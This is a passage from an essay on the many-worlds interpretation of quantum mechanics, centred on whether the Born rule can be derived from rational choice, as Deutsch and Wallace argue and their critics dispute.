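Most of the lost confidence goes to the other version of many-worlds, as Yudkowsky said it should. But single-world theories also triple their share, because Bayes's theorem raises the probability of every hypothesis that makes the gap unsurprising by the same factor. If they started at one in a million, they would end at about three in a million, and he could reasonably ignore them. So his reply works only if single-world theories were already extremely improbable on other grounds. He thought they were, because of simplicity and relativity. But his argument from simplicity compared many-worlds only with collapse, and the comparison is less clear once both programs have to include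 the Born rule.

### Opinion and experiment since 2008

The debate that Yudkowsky wanted closed was still going in 2025, when Nature surveyed more than 1,100 researchers, most of them physicists. According to Scientific American's reprint of the results, *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025), 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, a loose family of views that descends from Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. Many-worlds got 15%, Bohm's theory 7% and spontaneous collapse 4%. Another 17% chose views on which quantum mechanics describes only what people know. Nature (2025) later admitted it had wrongly grouped many-worlds with another interpretation, consistent histories. Only three people wrote in to say they preferred consistent histories, and none had ticked the joint option, so the 15% probably changes little. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem,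 measured* (2025) broke the results down by career stage and found a similar diversity of views in every generation.

A vote can't show that many-worlds is false, and Yudkowsky's point was that physicists were judging it by the wrong standard. The survey's details are more awkward for him. Among those who chose Copenhagen, 63% said that the wavefunction is only information about the probabilities of results, and 29% said that it is real. The larger group, nearly a quarter of all respondents, presumably doesn't believe that anything physical collapses, so Yudkowsky's complaints about collapse as a physical law don't apply to their view. To persuade them, he would have to argue that the wavefunction is real, the step that Porter had questioned. Only 24% of respondents thought that their favourite interpretation was actually correct, so most didn't share his conclusion or his confidence.

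Experiments could eventually do more than surveys. Aaronson described a proposal by the physicist Dirk Bouwmeester and colleagues to test, roughly, whether a gravitational field can be in a superposition of two states that differ by at least a Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. He expected quantum mechanics to pass, but noted that nobody had tested it under those conditions. If interference failed to appear, he wrote, the parallel universes would vanish "with a single experiment".

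The novelist Greg Egan questioned this in the comments. He suggested that gravity might destroy the interference by ordinary decoherence, in which case the other branches would still exist. Aaronson agreed that this was possible, but said that if the decoherence were irreversible for some fundamental reason, he would no longer feel forced to believe in the other branches, even if unitary evolution still held. A positive result would support many-worlds, because it would extend the evidence for unitary evolution to a new domain. But it would not explain the Born rule, which experimenters would have to assume to calculate how much interference to expect.

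## Can the Born rule be derived from rational choice?

Defenders of many-worlds had a candidate derivation of the Born rule nine years before Yudkowsky called the rule an open problem. In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999), David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, tried to derive the rule from the way a rational person bets. He imagined such a person accepting all of quantum theory except its statements about probability. He argued that she must still bet as though each outcome had its Born-rule probability, and that the rule means nothing more than this. David Wallace later turned the argument into a formal proof.

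### Deutsch's argument

Suppose a measurement has two outcomes with equal amplitudes, and a bet pays x on "up" and y on "down". In many-worlds, one of the bettor's successors gets x and the other gets y. The payoffs are in units of utility, which means how much she values them. The value of the bet, V(x, y), is the sure payment that she would consider exactly as good. The argument needs three assumptions about V:

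- V(x + k, y + k) = V(x, y) + k. Getting an extra k in both branches is the same as getting k for certain on top of the bet.
- V(−x, −y) = −V(x, y). Whoever takes the other side of the bet has the opposite payoffs, so the bet is worth the opposite amount to them.
- V(y, x) = V(x, y). It makes no difference which outcome carries which payoff.

Take the bet with reversed signs, which is worth −V(x, y), and add x + y to both payoffs. The payoff −x becomes y, and −y becomes x, so

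V(y, x) = x + y − V(x, y)

By the third assumption, the left-hand side also equals V(x, y), so V(x, y) = (x + y)/2. A bet that pays 10 or 4 is worth 7, just as if each outcome had a probability of one half.

Now let "up" have weight 2/3 and "down" 1/3. In the up branch, somebody measures a second particle that has two equally weighted outcomes, without changing the payoff. The up branch had amplitude √(2/3), so each of the two resulting branches has amplitude √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3), the same as the down branch's. Two of the three equal branches pay x and one pays y. If the value of a bet on equal branches is the average payoff, this bet is worth (2x + y)/3, which is the value the Born rule gives.

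Deutsch had proved the averaging rule only for two branches. Placing bets inside bets extends it to four. To extend it to three, let v be the value of a bet on three equal branches, and add a fourth equal branch that pays v. The larger bet combines a bet worth v with a payment of v, so it is also worth v. By the four-branch rule, it is worth the average of its four payoffs, so v must be the average of the first three. The same method covers the earlier weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Deutsch handled weights that are not fractions by bounding them above and below with fractions.

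### The assumption about swapping

*Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (Barnum, Caves and colleagues, 1999) objected that Deutsch had never stated the third assumption. He labelled each state by its payoffs, so a bet and its swapped version had the same symbol, and he treated them as equal. Without the swap, the other two assumptions are compatible with the absurd rule that "up" always happens, which makes every bet worth x. Barnum and colleagues also saw no reason to allow the swap only for equal amplitudes, since amplitudes have no connection with probability at this stage. If the bettor could also swap payoffs at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that bet would be worth (x + y)/2 too, the value given by branch counting.

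They added that the standard axioms of rational preference already imply that people act on probabilities of some kind, so Deutsch had not derived probability from nothing. In *Everettian Rationality*, Wallace (2002) conceded this but defended the swap. He argued that the critics treated measurement as a basic operation, whereas in many-worlds it is an ordinary physical process that can fit two descriptions.

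Suppose the experimenter flips the atom's spin just before measuring it, and pays x if the device reads "down" and y if it reads "up". The flip can be counted as part of the measurement, which makes this the original bet with the readings relabelled, or as part of the preparation, which makes it the swapped bet on an atom in the flipped state. With equal amplitudes, the flipped state is the same as the original, so the same process is both bets and they must have the same value. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flip changes the state, so the argument no longer shows that the two bets have equal value, as it should not.

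Wallace pointed out that this defence also assumes what he called measurement neutrality, that is, that the bettor doesn't care how a device works as long as it makes the right measurement. Someone who believes in branch counting would care, because one device might contain a random-number generator that starts whenever the result is "up" and creates a trillion up branches for a single down branch. The derivation also requires the wavefunction to be the whole physical state. In Bohm's theory, two processes with the same wavefunction can have different particle positions, so a bettor could have reason to prefer one of them.

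### Wallace's axioms

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, derived measurement neutrality from more basic axioms, and he developed the proof further in his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse*. Four of the axioms concern what the agent can do. She can give any reward in any branch (reward availability), divide a branch into parts of any weights (branching availability), and discard the record of a result once she has her reward (erasure). Acts that differ slightly enough from an available act are also available (problem continuity). The other six restrict her preferences:

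| Axiom | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Ordering | She ranks all available acts consistently, with ties allowed |
| Diachronic consistency | If her successors will all prefer one later act to another, she prefers it now |
| Microstate indifference | She ignores microscopic differences that make no difference to the large-scale situation |
| Branching indifference | She doesn't mind whether a branch divides, provided that every part has the same reward |
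| State supervenience | Her preferences depend only on the physical states that her acts produce |
| Solution continuity | A tiny change to two acts doesn't overturn her preference between them |

An agent is offered two bets, one that gives a reward on "up" and one that gives the same reward on "down", at equal amplitudes. After either bet, her successors can erase the record of the result and keep what they won. With erasure, the two bets lead to the same final state, so by state supervenience she is indifferent between them. Her successors don't mind the erasure, because of branching indifference, and by diachronic consistency she doesn't mind it in advance. She must therefore be indifferent between the original bets, so Wallace no longer has to assume that swapping the rewards makes no difference to her.

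Branching indifference is also the axiom that rules out branch counting. Someone who counts branches values a reward on "up" more if an irrelevant measurement will later divide the up branch. Branching indifference and diachronic consistency together require her to value it the same either way. Without branching indifference, the derivation fails at the step that divides the heavier branch, because someone who counts branches will think the division has changed the bet.

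Wallace defends the axiom on practical grounds. Nobody could act on a preference about branching, because it happens constantly and there is no definite number of branches. In *One world versus many* (2009), Kent calls it incoherent to build a mathematically precise decision theory on vague branches. Wallace answers that the precision belongs to his model, and that the axiom is meant to stop anyone from exploiting it. His defence gives a good reason not to count branches, but it rests on a fact about physics, and Kent argues that a rational person could violate some of the axioms even if branches and weights were exact.

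### Does reason require the axioms?

*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), in a passage added after Wallace's proof appeared, objects that he shows only that his assumptions imply the Born rule. The philosopher David Albert illustrated the same worry with a rule he did not mean seriously, which multiplies each branch's weight by the observer's body mass, on the grounds that there is more of her in the branches where she is fatter.

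Wallace replies that this rule violates diachronic consistency. Suppose a bet pays 100 on "up" and nothing on "down", and the two branches have equal weight. Under the rule, the bet is worth 50 if both successors weigh 70 kilograms, but 60 if the winner grows to 84 and the loser slims to 56. The agent therefore wants the winner to overeat and the loser to diet, but neither has any reason to, so she would have to hire minders to force them. Because branching never stops, such conflicts would keep arising, and Wallace thinks they would make rational action impossible.

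This works against fatness, which successors can alter, but it depends on how strictly an agent must respect her successors' wishes. Wallace grants that a person who copies himself once and sends the copy off to do something unpleasant is perhaps callous but not irrational. He counts conflicts between an agent and her successors as irrational only because branching is everywhere.

The philosopher Huw Price, who objected to the Deutsch–Wallace approach in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), questioned whether an agent should trade one successor's interests against another's at all. Wallace credits him with suggesting that the agent might treat her successors as a just ruler treats subjects, and refuse to let one suffer for the benefit of the rest. Wallace answers that she can express most of this by assigning suffering a very low utility. But if she rejects every bet that leaves a successor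 suffering, however small the branch, she violates continuity. He admits that continuity serves mainly to rule out infinitely good or bad rewards in the proof, so Price's rule is a smaller threat to the Born rule than it looks.

Mandolesi (2015), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, found some problems in the mathematics and suggested corrections. Mandolesi (2018), the second part, makes the more serious criticism that the concepts and axioms are ambiguous, and denies that the theorem makes it rational for believers in many-worlds to decide by the Born rule. Wallace would answer that an agent who lacked consistent preferences over time, or who tried to track every branching, could not carry out any plan. He also points out that the Born rule satisfies all his axioms, so many-worlds does leave a rational way to act. But this shows only that following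 the rule is permissible. To show that it is compulsory, he needs every axiom to be compulsory, and branching indifference in particular looks more like a concession to what agents can manage than a requirement of rationality.

Mandolesi also mentions an older charge of circularity. The derivation requires branches to bet on, but decoherence separates branches only approximately. Physicists normally ignore components with tiny amplitudes because they are improbable, but calling them improbable presupposes the Born rule. Wallace replies, in a passage Adlam and Barandes quote, that structures of very low amplitude are not "robustly present" and are a mere "trick of the light". On this view, small amplitude makes a branch less real, or at least less definite, before any probabilities are assigned.

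Adlam and Barandes object that an approximation has to be justified within the theory that uses it. An astronomer who treats a slightly flattened planet as a sphere can calculate how much this changes what she will observe. In many-worlds, nobody can work out what difference a small amplitude makes to an observer without first knowing how amplitudes relate to observation. Adlam and Barandes also ask what sets the threshold below which a branch stops being robust. Wallace can accept a vague threshold, since most large objects have one. He has more trouble explaining why an observer in a low-amplitude branch should regard herself as an illusion.

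### Bets and observed frequencies

Even a flawless proof would only show how to act if many-worlds is true. An experimenter who has counted 9,000 ups in 10,000 measurements wants to know whether her count is evidence for many-worlds. Wallace says his 2009 proof doesn't address this and refers to other work that does. Kent uses toy models of many-worlds to argue that branch weights can exist without guiding rational decisions or the testing of theories, and that these two roles are logically separate. If he is right, a proof that weights should guide bets doesn't establish that observed frequencies support many-worlds.

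For single-world theories, Kent suggests doing without fundamental probabilities. A theory would count as good if it allowed a short description of everything that happens, including the results it can't predict. The experimenter's list of 10,000 results, for example, compresses to about 4,700 bits. A single world contains only that list, but in many-worlds every possible list exists, including those that don't compress, so Kent's proposal has no counterpart there. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, reply that this substitute for probability has conceptual problems of its own, and that Kent's worries about many-worlds also apply to single-world theories.

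Wallace makes a similar comparison. Suppose the British government announces that it openly watches one person in ten million, chosen at random, and sceptics say that it watches tens of thousands. Anyone who learns she is being watched should conclude that the government is lying, although if it is honest, five or six people will reach that conclusion wrongly. A good rule can therefore mislead some people who follow it. But those five or six are a small minority when everybody in Britain is counted equally, whereas the misled observers in many-worlds are a small minority only by weight.

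Yudkowsky doubts that the Born rule can be derived from decision theory, because what he will see doesn't seem to depend on what he cares about. If he resolved to care only about the versions of himself who win tomorrow's lottery, he would still expect to wake up and see losing numbers.

Wallace's axioms allow an agent to ignore a branch only if its weight is zero, so he is not free to choose which versions of himself to care about. The losers will still care about their own lives, and diachronic consistency requires him to care about them in advance, which makes his resolution irrational. But he will see losing numbers whether or not he is rational, and a Geiger counter, which has no preferences, also produces records that fit the Born rule.

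A defender can answer that tomorrow there will be winners and losers whatever he resolves, and no further fact about which of them he will mostly be. This is consistent, but it gives him a reason to plan for losing numbers without a reason to expect them. Hanson made a related complaint about derivations from symmetry. He wrote that because many-worlds is deterministic, there is no room for "choosing" a probability rule to go with it, and any probability that experiments can verify must be calculable from within the theory. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to the derivation as an explanation, though not to the theorem.

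### The form of the rule and its meaning

Barnum and colleagues prefer Gleason's theorem to Deutsch's argument, although the theorem shows only what form probabilities must take if there are any. Its main condition is that an outcome's probability must not depend on which alternatives the experimenter measures along with it. Branch counting fails this condition, because the share it gives an outcome depends on how many alternatives have nonzero amplitude. Wallace replies that a believer in many-worlds would still need decision theory to explain why branches should have probabilities.

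Aaronson has a simpler argument for the square. A rotation of the spin can turn a definite "up", with amplitudes 1 and 0, into the earlier state with amplitudes 0.949 and 0.316. The squares of the amplitudes' moduli still add up to one, but the cubes add up to only 0.885. For any power other than one or two, the only linear changes that preserve the total are those that shuffle the amplitudes or alter their phases, which would leave no interesting physics. The first power, restricted to non-negative numbers, gives ordinary probability theory. The argument explains why a theory in which states evolve as they do in quantum theory should use squares, but like Gleason's theorem it assumes that some function of the amplitudes gives probabilities.

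Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll proposed a rival derivation in 2014. Like Vaidman's sleeping-pill case, it starts from an observer's uncertainty about which branch she is in before she learns the result. Sebens and Carroll propose that her confidence should not depend on what happens elsewhere in the universe. When the branches have equal amplitudes, changes to the surroundings can exchange their roles, so she should be equally confident of each. Dividing heavier branches into branches of equal amplitude then gives the Born rule. Kent objected that her brain is in the same state in every branch until the result affects it, so it is unclear whether there are yet several observers she might be. The proposal concerns what she should believe, so it comes closer than betting advice to what Yudkowsky wanted, but it still needs a reason why her beliefs should respect this symmetry.

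### The argument of *Against Many Worlds*

In July 2026 Adlam and Barandes argued that no such reason can exist. They write that symmetry helps to predict where a dart will land only if it is a symmetry of the way people throw, and nothing in many-worlds corresponds to the throw, just as nothing corresponds to drawing a marble from the jar. This is part of their general argument that proponents of many-worlds cannot postulate the Born rule, deduce it, or infer it from experience.

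A Born-rule postulate would have to assign probabilities to something, but the basic laws of many-worlds contain only the wavefunction. Branches emerge from the wavefunction through decoherence. Adlam and Barandes compare postulating probabilities for branches to deriving tables and chairs from chemistry and then stipulating that they are yellow. A theorist could make branches fundamental, but many-worlds would then need extra structure, as many single-world theories do, and lose much of its appeal.

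They also deny that anyone can deduce probabilities from premises that contain none. Defenders therefore add principles of rationality, and a sceptic can ask why she should follow them. Defenders can't answer that she will probably do better, because they haven't yet given "probably" a meaning. In some branches people break every principle and prosper. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after the *Seinfeld* character who succeeds by defying good sense. Nor can defenders argue that the sceptic is certain to lose, since in some branches the person betting against her never collects. Wallace's partial answer is that most single-world decision theorists simply postulate that people should bet according to known chances. That puts many-worlds in the same position as its rivals, but he had claimed to prove the dictum they postulate.

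The remaining option is to expect Born-rule frequencies in future because physicists have always found them. This expectation may be correct if there is only one world, but in many-worlds every possible sequence of future results follows every past one, so an experimenter can't learn from her past results which branch she will be in. Adlam and Barandes conclude that the uniformity between past and future she would have to assume "could not possibly be true", because the vast majority of branches break the pattern.

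This last step is not justified. It relies on what most branches do, but Adlam and Barandes themselves say that counting branches is not well defined. The branches that continue the pattern have almost all the weight, so many-worlds doesn't make the assumption false. But an experimenter who relies on the assumption has to treat weight as a guide to what she will see, and neither Deutsch nor Wallace has shown why she should.
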